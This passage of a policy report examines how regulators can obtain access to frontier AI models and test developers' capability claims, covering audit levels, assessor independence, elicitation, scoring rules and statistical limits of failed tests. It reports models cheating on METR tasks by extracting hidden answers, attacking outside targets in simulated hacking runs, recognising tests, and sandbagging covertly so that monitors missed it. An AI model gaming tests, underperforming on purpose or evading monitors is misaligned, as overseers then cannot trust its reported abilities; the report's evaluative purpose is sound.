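Under Article 92, the AI Office must consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states, before using this power. It can evaluate a model only if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient to assess compliance, or if it is investigating systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. The office can appoint outside experts to run an evaluation on its behalf, and will probably have to because it has few people for the work. Before the powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported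 that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety.

It is less clear whether the Commission can demand access to a model that the developer has not released. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Huxiu points out that the model that broke into Hugging Face may have been outside the law's main duties for that reason. According to Arab48, however, Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. The Commission requires developers to notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so it should at least learn that such a model exists. But notification does not amount to a right to test the model, and a test would be most useful before release.

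The European Commission's options depend partly on how it obtained its evidence. *Article 93* lets it request measures to reduce a risk if its own evaluation of the model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but apparently not on the basis of documents alone. The article separately lets it request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model where "necessary and appropriate". If the developer offers commitments during talks, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

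The July regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if a risk of serious damage makes the case urgent and the evidence shows, at first sight, a breach of the AI Act. Crossing a capability threshold is not in itself a breach, so if a developer reports a dangerous model and follows all the rules, the Commission would have little ground for an emergency order and would have to rely on Article 93.

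### Early access in the United States

Executive Order 14409, as printed in the Federal Register, makes government access to models voluntary. A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer may provide access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners", and may help the government choose those partners. The period is measured from the release to partners, which may come before the public release, although news reports often describe it as 30 days before public release. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer could offer only two days.

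The order does not specify what kind of access the government gets, which could be anything from the ability to send prompts to the weights themselves. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so the government cannot use it to check a claim about biological weapons.

Within those limits, the NSA has one advantage over anyone who uses published tests, because developers cannot train a model on classified tasks they have never seen. If the developer in the example had prepared its model for a well-known public test, the classified test would probably reveal this. The NSA would learn much less about a model that refuses the tasks, unless the developer agreed to supply a version that does not refuse them.

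The administration had finalised the framework for this access by early August and discussed it with companies at the White House, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. In September, CBS News found that the framework was still unpublished. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* notes that people familiar with the vetting told Politico it would cover only the top models from American developers. If so, a cheaper or foreign model with the same abilities would not go through this vetting.

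De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, doubts that the arrangement is voluntary in practice and suggests that companies probably take part because resisting would be worse for them. While officials were drafting the framework, an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 gradually over two weeks. Such pressure may get officials better access than the order's text suggests. It also leaves developers with no written rule to cite if they think the government has asked for too much.

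### Evaluators inside the company

The closest form of access is embedded evaluation. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, which the AI Office published on 27 November 2026, defines this as giving independent outsiders "employee-like access" to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period.

An evaluator in that position could learn about the second run in the example without already knowing that it existed. They might hear about it from the engineer who ran it, or attend the meeting where managers chose which result to publish. They could also see models that the company uses but never sells. They cannot find an ability that nobody, including the company, has yet managed to bring out. After months of working alongside the staff, an evaluator may also come to share their view of what counts as a problem. The AI Office raises the possibility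 of rotating evaluators and imposing cooling-off periods.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier* to commit the company to embedded outside evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. These promises are worth little to a regulator until someone settles the terms, because a company could keep its promise while withholding internal deployment logs and forbidding publication. In late November the AI Office was still asking experts what the terms should be. It asked whether evaluators should see training data, internal deployment logs and incident records, who should resolve disputes about the scope of their work, and on what grounds a company could redact or delay a report.

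The AI Office has scheduled an online workshop on these questions for January 2027 and particularly invites people who have already conducted embedded evaluations. It also cites proposals from Apollo Research, which tests models for developers, and from the AI Evaluator Forum. A regulator could check a company's contract against the Forum's proposal, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*.

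### How much assurance an audit provides

When an outside assessor reports that a developer's claim is sound, the regulator needs to know how much the assessor took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that assessors can state this in their audit reports.

| Level | What the auditor does | How soon it could apply |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examines mainly a particular system and relies heavily on information from the company | Matches the best current practice; proposed as the baseline for all frontier AI |
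| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the company | Proposed as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted and covers a fuller range of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Does enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

By this account, no audit available today can rule out that a developer deceived the auditor. An auditor working at AAL-1 could in good faith confirm the example model's score of 12 even if the company had supplied a weakened version. A regulator can still use such an audit to catch honest mistakes, which may be more common than fraud. If it suspects fraud, it needs its own access to the weights and logs, or an informant.

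Under the proposal, auditors would also examine the whole company, because harm can come from a model it never releases and a good test result means little if decision-makers ignore it. Auditors should state the conditions under which their findings hold, and the findings should lapse when those conditions change.

An AAL describes how thorough an audit was, but a regulator could misread a high AAL as a sign that the model is safe. An AAL-2 audit might find that a model has crossed the threshold, and a harmless model might have had only an AAL-1 audit.

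### Who chooses and pays the assessor

Developers usually arrange outside assessments through private contracts, and they can influence the timing, the scope and what gets published. An assessor who wants another contract has a reason to be lenient. To address this, Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that prevent a company from shopping for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

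Brundage and colleagues still argue for private auditors. Governments may lack the expertise and speed to do the work alone, and companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under strict terms. But financial auditors paid by their clients have missed large frauds, after which the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to supervise auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI.

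Two California bills deal with outside assessors. SB 813, in its 2025 form, would have the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would give certified developers some protection from lawsuits. Developers would have a strong reason to seek out the most lenient certifier, so the scheme would depend on how firmly the state supervised the certifiers. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state. Neither bill, in its 2025 form, would let officials test a model themselves.

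In the European Union, the Commission appoints the experts for an evaluation under Article 92. Under the July regulation, it must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any AI developer, and whether the expert has had contracts with one during at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert, and the Commission can dismiss one whose independence comes into serious doubt. But the people who know most about testing frontier models have often worked for the companies that make them. The regulation seems to allow the Commission to appoint them, because it does not disqualify everyone who has had a contract with a developer.

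The AI Office is working on a similar problem with the evaluators whom developers hire to meet their own duties. In July it presented experts from 19 organisations with a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence, and in October it published its response as the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Evaluators should be free of the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants suggested clarifications to the criteria for financial and management independence, which is not surprising, since developers pay the evaluators. A regulator could at least use the scores to decide how much weight to give each evaluator's findings.

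Government bodies can lack independence too. The NSA's Director, who decides which models the executive order covers, also helps develop the benchmark. The Federation of American Scientists objects that no outsider can catch an error. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as third-party assessors, while federal agencies keep the final decision. These centres have secure facilities and staff with relevant experience, and their sponsoring agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for money. The federation concedes that another assessor would add time and cost.

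The objection is sound, although combining the two roles is not unusual. The European Commission also designs its own evaluations and acts on the results. The difference is that a developer in Europe can see and answer the Commission's preliminary findings before any fine. The research centres proposed as a remedy would be independent of developers, but they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They could probably tell the agency that a test was technically flawed, but they would be less able to tell it that the threshold was wrong.

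### Secret tests and trade secrets

Governments have good reasons to keep test tasks secret. Developers could train models on published tasks, and a detailed list of what the NSA tests might reveal which attacks it can carry out or fears most. Semafor's commentary adds that the framework's real purpose is to give the government a head start on new abilities, some of them useful for attack. It says nobody should expect the framework to certify a model as safe, and it acknowledges that the public would not accept secret methods for approving medicines.

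De Mooy replies that the government can publish the threshold and still classify the test. For decades, the government published which encryption key lengths required an export licence, so companies knew their obligations, but it kept its assessment methods secret. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, has also urged the White House to release the framework.

The comparison with encryption is limited because anyone can check the length of a key, but no single number measures hacking ability. De Mooy suggests a public screen based on computing power or capability, which would tell a developer whether to expect a review but not how it would turn out. Even so, she has the stronger argument about the threshold itself. A developer can't game a published description of the ability that concerns the government, and without one, outsiders can't judge whether the secret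 tasks measure the right thing.

Developers have their own secrets to protect, including the weights of a frontier model, which are worth a great deal of money. Anyone who stole the weights would get the model without its safeguards, so a careless assessor could cause the harm that the threshold exists to prevent. The July regulation requires the Commission to check an expert's security arrangements before appointing that expert. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of an audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Evaluators can also work with the weights on the company's machines, so no copy leaves the building.

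Secrecy can also be unfair to a developer if the Commission relies on documents containing another company's secrets. Under the July regulation, the developer may see the file after receiving the preliminary findings, and has at least 21 days to reply to them. Its staff get redacted versions of the documents mentioned in the findings. Named outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the full file, but may not share it with their client. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold material even from them, if the harm from disclosing it would outweigh its importance to the developer's defence.

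The hardest conflict is over logging. The regulator wants the developer to stop recording what officials do with the model, so that the test questions stay secret, but the developer's security team wants a record of everyone who accesses the weights, usually for good reason. The regulation allows the Commission to switch off only as much logging as the evaluation requires, but does not say who should monitor access while logging is off. An independent custodian could keep the record and open it only if someone suspected a theft.

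## Repeating the capability tests

A regulator with access to a model can repeat the developer's tests and add some of its own. It should decide how to interpret the scores before seeing them, because anyone who has already seen a score can usually think of a reason to prefer the rule that gives the result they want.

1. Write down what the threshold means and what score would suggest that the model has crossed it.
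2. Obtain the version that the developer intends to release, and a version without safeguards.
3. Choose tasks that the developer has not seen.
4. Elicit the model's best performance through prompts, tools, further training and a large enough computing budget.
5. Run each task several times.
6. Score the runs by a rule published in advance.
7. Compare the scores with the developer's and explain any gap.

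### Setting up the test

OpenAI bases several of its pass marks on human experts' scores. On 322 questions about virology experiments, 36 virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set the pass mark at 31%, roughly what the best fifth of the virologists achieved. Astra scored 55.8%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

Some abilities have no obvious human baseline for comparison. In newer tests for the Critical level in biology, OpenAI gives a model part of an unpublished set of laboratory results and asks it to predict the rest. The company surveyed 14 outside experts to help it choose the cutoff scores, and still calls them preliminary. On one test, about how mutations change a human protein, Astra scored 0.40, below the cutoff of 0.60. A rough cutoff may be the best available for now, but a regulator should give it weight only if the evaluator recorded it before seeing the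 model's score.

The evaluator also has to make sure it is testing the right model, since two versions with the same name can differ a great deal. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, received a second version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview after it had published results for the first. The second did much better on the same simulated cyberattack. "Notable capability jumps do not always require new model releases," AISI wrote in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

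A version of a model without safeguards (OpenAI's term is "helpful-only") does not always score higher than the ordinary version. On the protein test, a helpful-only Astra scored 0.35, a little below the ordinary version. On a test about how well coronaviruses enter cells, it scored 0.45, while the ordinary version scored 0.42. Regulators should test both versions and use the higher score, as OpenAI did on the protein test.

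Developers can train on public test questions by accident, so fresh tasks matter even when nobody suspects cheating. In ExploitBench, a public test, a model must turn known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, into working attacks. Astra got full marks even at its lowest reasoning setting. OpenAI suspected that memory had inflated the score, because in one task the model failed with the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. The company then built a new edition from flaws that became known after Astra's training data ended. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on an Italian website, reports that the score fell from 100% to 39%, although the two percentages may not measure exactly the same thing and the newer flaws may be harder. Astra still plainly had the ability, since it found two previously unknown flaws during the new test.

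Evaluators should also check the test files for hints. OpenAI retired a protein-binding test partly because the name of one setting revealed how many of the five candidates were correct, and some interim versions of the model had detected this.

### Prompts, tools and further training

Small changes in a prompt can change a model's behaviour a lot. AISI gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. The model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. These figures measure propensity rather than ability, but evaluators should expect ability scores to depend on wording too. They should try several prompts and record the ones that failed.

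The harness can matter even more. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, gives two results for the same model on the same day in September 2026. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that used features OpenAI had designed for its own models.

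The difference came mainly from memory. In the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote for itself. The other harness also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations to fit its context window. This harness was cheaper to run as well, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000. Astra scored 96.7% in the other harness even with its reasoning setting at "none", so no amount of extra reasoning in the standard harness made up for the poorer memory.

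OpenAI already knew how much these features could matter. Five weeks before the Astra result, it had published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), about an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. An outside evaluator who tested Sol with the standard harness would have reported, in good faith, about a third of the score the model could reach.

ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score because they answer different questions. The standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different companies, while the developer's own harness gives a better idea of what one model can do. To check a threshold claim, a regulator should normally use the higher score. It should not mix the two. A widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol had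 used the standard harness. (The Next Web had made the same mistake in its own coverage.)

Further training, or fine-tuning, is the most demanding form of elicitation because the evaluator needs the model's weights or a training service from the developer. The evaluator briefly trains the model on worked examples of similar tasks so that it learns the format, uses its tools properly or stops refusing. A developer may fairly object that the training created a new ability if it required months and rare data, but this objection is much weaker if an attacker could do the same training in a weekend and gain the ability too.

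### Attempts and computing budget

If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task and its attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.9^n, which is 65% for ten attempts and 88% for twenty. In real tests, there can also be a large gap between solving a task at least once and solving it usually. When the security firm Irregular tested Astra on ten long hacking exercises, the model solved nine of them at least once, but its average success rate was 59%.

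Test results also depend on whether the model learns that an attempt has failed. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit answers repeatedly, either telling them after each submission whether it was right or confirming only that it had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, repeated submissions raised scores by 25.2 percentage points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Someone breaking into a computer usually knows at once whether an exploit has worked, but someone trying to grow a pathogen may wait weeks to find out, or may never be sure. Feedback after every attempt is therefore realistic in many cyber tests but probably too generous in biological ones.

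The same researchers, most of them at AISI, measured how much a larger computing budget helps. They counted the budget in tokens, and the gains varied widely:

| Test | Usual budget | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million tokens | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 tokens | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million tokens | 30 million | 0.3 points |
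| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 tokens | 10 million | 0.3 points |

An evaluator can't know in advance which kind of test it has. It can find out by plotting the share of tasks solved against the tokens used and checking whether the curve is still rising at the end. McFadyen and colleagues calculate the slope at the largest budget as

*g = (y(B) − y(B/2)) / log₁₀ 2*

where y(B) is the percentage solved with the full budget B and y(B/2) the percentage solved with half of it. The result is the number of points the model would gain from ten times the budget if the trend held. They treat anything below 1 as a plateau. Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of hacking tasks with 25 million tokens and 43% with 50 million. The slope is 3 / 0.301, or about 10, so the 43% mostly reflects where the evaluator stopped paying. On AISI's set of 71 short hacking tasks, all ten models that the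 researchers examined were still improving at 50 million tokens.

Newer models generally make better use of a large token budget, so a limit that was adequate for last year's model may hide much of what this year's can do. AISI sometimes limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare them over time. GPT-5.5 reliably solved five of the six longest hacking tasks under that limit, and it solved the sixth on every attempt when the limit was removed.

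### Whose budget the test should match

McFadyen and colleagues note that results at high budgets help evaluators judge what well-resourced attackers could do. Low-budget results indicate how accessible an ability is to everyone else. The evaluator should therefore base the test budget on the person the threshold describes.

Skill separates these attackers more than money for computing does. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token attempt at a long simulated cyberattack at roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The cost falls to about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, two models whose weights anyone can download. Ten attempts with Claude would cost about $850, which a determined individual could afford. But a novice may not know which tools to connect, and may not notice when the model's plan is wrong.

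A regulator could start from budgets like the ones below. The dollar figures are illustrative, and the regulator would have to revise them as prices fall.

| Attacker | Computing budget | Prompts and harness | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | $1,000 | Publicly available software, with prompts written by non-experts | None |
| Criminal group | $100,000 | Adapted by a skilled team | Only if the weights are public or the developer sells training as a service |
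| State | As much as the regulator can afford | Built by specialists for the task | Yes, on the assumption that the state has stolen the weights |

A test that simulates a lone novice should still use the best free harness, because a novice can download one instead of writing it. No regulator could match a state attacker's budget. A regulator can extend the curve beyond the largest budget it tested, but it should label that part of the result as an estimate.

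OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity concerns what a model can do without human help and does not name an attacker, so it makes sense to test the model with ample time and computing power. In OpenAI's test on a widely used browser, Astra could run up to 64 helper agents at once and took 29 hours to build its first working attack. Astra would have failed a four-hour test with one agent.

### An independent test: AISI's network range

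AISI's best-known cyber test is "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with four sections and about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete a 32-step attack to take control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The steps depend on one another, so a model can't make up for one weak skill by doing well elsewhere, as it could on separate puzzles.

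Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it did so in three of ten attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The later version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts. For GPT-5.5, The Decoder reported two complete runs out of ten, and AISI later reported three. With so few runs, a difference of one completed run could easily be luck. By the summer, according to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were nearly completing the attack.

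The computing budget affected these results too. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on seven earlier models, reports that performance rose "log-linearly" with computing power, meaning each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount of progress, with no plateau. A later analysis by McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer Mythos Preview levelled off at a high average before it reached 100 million tokens. Tests produce this kind of plateau when a model has almost run out of steps to complete, which is a sign that AISI needs a harder range.

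The range is easier to attack than a well-defended network. No defenders monitor it or try to remove intruders, and it lacks many ordinary defensive tools. A model also faces no penalty for setting off an alarm, whereas a real intruder might lose access within minutes. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network, and said it could not be sure about well-defended ones. If a threshold requires attacks on "hardened targets", completing the range would be relevant evidence but not enough.

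A failure on a range can be just as hard to interpret. The first version of Mythos Preview did not complete AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary computer network that comes before the equipment, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking such equipment. The later version completed the range in three out of ten attempts.

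AISI says it is building ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to intrusions. These would be much closer to what the higher cyber thresholds describe. They will also need more careful scoring, because evaluators will have to decide how much an intruder must achieve before being caught to count as successful.

### How scoring rules change the result

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and got three very different results from the same runs. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the set as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR uses the tasks to estimate a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

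Sol often cheated. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depended on what METR did with such runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours |
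| Count it as success | more than 270 hours |

METR did not regard any of these numbers as robust. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model could not have solved the task honestly, which nobody knows to be true. Leaving those runs out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most useful to METR for measuring a strong model. Counting cheating as success credits the model with software work it did not do. The best remedy is to repair the faulty tasks and run them again. If there is no time for that, a regulator should count cheating by the rule it published beforehand and also report the results from the other two methods.

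In a cyber test, a forbidden shortcut may itself be evidence of hacking ability. ExploitGym, which OpenAI also adapted for its honeypot experiment, gives credit only if the model broke in through the intended flaw. This is a sensible way to measure one skill under controlled conditions, but the theft of a hospital's records does the same harm whichever flaw the intruder used. The evaluator should therefore score unintended break-ins separately instead of discarding them.

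The way refusals are scored can also determine whether a model reaches a pass mark. OpenAI has a set of 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, with a pass mark of 80%. Astra answered 38 correctly, or 63.3%. OpenAI counted refusals and incomplete answers as correct, which raised the total to 54, or 90%. SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that tests models for biological risk, leaves refused questions out, which would give Astra 38 out of 44, or about 86%. Both methods put Astra above the mark, but a regulator that used the raw score would have concluded that it was below.

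### Comparing the results with the developer's

The regulator's score can differ from the developer's without anyone being dishonest, so the regulator should first check for differences whose effect it can calculate. OpenAI and SecureBio both tested Astra on what appears to be the same set of virology questions. OpenAI's adjusted score was 63.1%, and SecureBio's was 57.8%. Under SecureBio's rule on refusals, OpenAI's score would be 55.8 / 92.7, or about 60.2%, so the scoring rule accounts for a little over half of the gap. The remaining 2.4 points could come from chance, or from SecureBio having tested a pre-release version. Since all these scores are far above the 31% mark, a regulator could reasonably stop investigating the gap at this point.

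Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws but did not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". OpenAI, however, reported that Astra had broken into a hardened browser and the core of a hardened operating system. The Critical threshold refers to hardened targets, so this discrepancy affects whether the model is judged to have crossed it.

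Both accounts may be accurate. The two organisations attacked different products and may define "hardened" differently. Protections can easily vary even between builds of the same product. OpenAI's experts found that Astra's first attack on the browser had worked against a build without some of the usual protections, and the model needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public version. OpenAI also gave the model a very large budget. A regulator could settle much of this by asking for the exact versions and configurations, then running Astra against Irregular's hardest targets with OpenAI's harness and budget. If Astra still failed, the regulator would have good reason to ask whether two successes amount to "many hardened real-world critical systems".

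The regulator should also check how independent the outside evaluator was. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but acknowledges that OpenAI could have blocked conclusions based on non-public information. It also warns readers not to treat the work as formal oversight. METR's view that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement rested partly on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. That judgment is informative, but a regulator should not count it as a second, fully independent measurement.

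### When a model may be holding back

The methods so far all assume that the model is trying its best. A low score is weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability if the model may be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), or if it behaves differently when it recognises a test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. A model could be aware of a test and still do its best, so awareness alone does not show that a score is too low, but it does remove a reason for trusting the score.

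Evaluation awareness was common in Astra. Apollo Research spent three days testing a nearly final version for deceptive behaviour. The model's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting, and in 50.6% at the highest. Astra rarely misbehaved in these tests, but Apollo did not regard that as substantial evidence about how the model would behave elsewhere. Tests of ability have a similar problem, though perhaps a milder one, because awareness affects a model's score only if the model has some reason to hide the ability.

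OpenAI also tested deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging. When it instructed Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, the model's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A drop that large could put a model below a pass mark it would otherwise reach. When OpenAI also told the model to avoid detection, automated monitors missed most of the sandbagging, and the company concluded that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Because the model was following instructions, these experiments don't show whether it would sandbag on its own. They do suggest that if a monitor detects no sandbagging, a regulator should not take that as proof that the model was trying.

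One check is to make the test look like ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff, restored each conversation up to its last turn and let Astra continue with simulated tools. It then asked another model to pick the real continuation from a pair. That model wrongly chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks. The rate in the original conversations, which came from a mixture of models, was only 0.76%. Astra's rate was well below Apollo's figures, but Apollo used a different kind of task.

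An evaluator can also compare test results with records of what the model does in everyday use. If a model regularly finds difficult security flaws for the developer's engineers but misses easier ones in the test, either the test is flawed or the model isn't trying its best. OpenAI learned from this kind of evidence, the break-in at Hugging Face, that it had underestimated a model. The comparison works well for programming and security, where staff leave plenty of logs. It is much less useful for biological weapons, because no legitimate user builds them, so the evaluator has to rely on substitute tasks, which the model may treat differently.

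Further training offers a more direct check. A model that is holding back an ability should recover it after training on a few correct answers, while a model that lacks the ability should improve slowly. A sudden jump would be good evidence that the first score was too low, but it would not prove sandbagging, since the model may have misunderstood the format. If the score does not move, the evaluator may have chosen poor examples or trained for too short a time. The helpful-only versions of Astra give only limited reassurance. They scored close to the ordinary version on the new biology tests, which suggests that refusals barely lowered the ordinary version's scores, but a model that has learned not to refuse could still underperform.

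The evaluator needs correct answers to train the model on. For the most dangerous tasks, it may not have any or may not want to store them in a file, but it can instead use a harmless task that needs the same skills. It should also keep some tasks out of the training to check whether the model has recovered a general ability or only memorised the examples.

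## What a negative result can and cannot show

If a model breaks into a well-defended network once without exploiting a fault in the test, that shows it can do so under the test conditions, but ten failed attempts would show only that it doesn't succeed very often. Most of the evidence that a model is below a threshold consists of such failures, so a regulator needs to know how much a given number of them rules out.

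### How much a run of failures rules out

Suppose a model has the same probability p of success on every attempt, and the outcome of one attempt does not affect the others. Its chance of failing n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. A regulator can ask how high p could be before a run of n failures became implausible, which by convention means less than 5% likely:

*(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

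For more than about 30 attempts the answer is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

When OpenAI tested GPT-5.3-Codex on simulated break-ins, it counted one success in 16 attempts as a pass. A model that failed all 16 attempts could still have a true success rate of about one in six.

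How sure a regulator should be after ten failures also depends on what it had reason to believe beforehand, so the failures alone do not justify 95% confidence that the success rate is below the 26% limit. If a weaker model from the same company had already succeeded at the task, the regulator should suspect that the test is flawed.

Even a 1% success rate may be too high. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a chance of 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts. Those attempts would cost about $360, based on AISI's estimate for a long simulated attack with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who can keep trying unnoticed needs only one success, but an attacker who gets locked out after the first alarm would need a much better model.

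To show that an attacker with 300 tries would probably fail, a regulator therefore needs far more than 300 failures of its own. Even after 3,000 failures, the true success rate could still be 0.1%, which would give the attacker about a 26% chance of succeeding at least once. Nobody is likely to run a 20-hour simulated attack 3,000 times. For long tasks, a regulator will have to combine the failures with other evidence, such as how far the model got before it failed.

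Small samples are just as imprecise when the model sometimes succeeds. The first version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts on AISI's network range, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for its success rate. ("Exact" means calculated from the probability of each possible count rather than from a bell-curve approximation.) The later version succeeded in six of ten, which gives about 26% to 88%. The intervals overlap so much that these counts alone would be weak evidence of improvement.

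### When the attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, but 300 attempts are often about 30 tasks tried ten times each. If the model always gets the same result on a given task, the other nine tries add no information, so the evaluator has only 30 independent results. The highest plausible success rate then rises from 1% to about 10%.

Real tests usually fall in between. With m tries per task and a correlation of ρ between tries on the same task, n attempts give about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.5 in the example, the 300 attempts are equivalent to about 55, and the limit is about 5%. When every attempt fails, the evaluator can't estimate ρ from the results, because they don't vary. The evaluator has to design the test to reduce the correlation, by varying the prompts, the tools and preferably the people running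 it.

A fault in the setup can make all the attempts fail together. If the harness silently blocks the model's network connection, even 300 failures are no evidence that the model lacks the capability. Laboratory scientists guard against this with a positive control, a sample that should give a positive result. AI evaluators can do the same by including a few tasks that the model has already solved elsewhere. If the model fails those too, the evaluators should repair the test before drawing any conclusion about the model.

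The limit also applies only to tasks like the ones in the test. Suppose one company in 50 uses a system that a model can always break into, and the model fails everywhere else. A test on 20 companies chosen at random would include no vulnerable companies about two-thirds of the time. But a criminal could scan thousands of companies for that system instead of choosing at random. For a threat like this, the average success rate matters less than whether the test included the kind of target the model is good at attacking.

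### A trial with novices in a biology laboratory

Some thresholds concern how much a model helps people, so a negative result for them has to come from a trial with human participants. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such trial in a physical laboratory, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They spent eight weeks on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless stand-ins for all the materials.

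The researchers gave all participants four hours of training in using language models, then randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and to models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

Participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

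The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The models seem to have helped with some of the steps. In cell culture, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. People with models also finished that task about six days sooner. In the four tasks that followed a basic pipetting exercise, the researchers tracked 22 steps, and 21 of them were completed by a larger share of the people with models than of those without.

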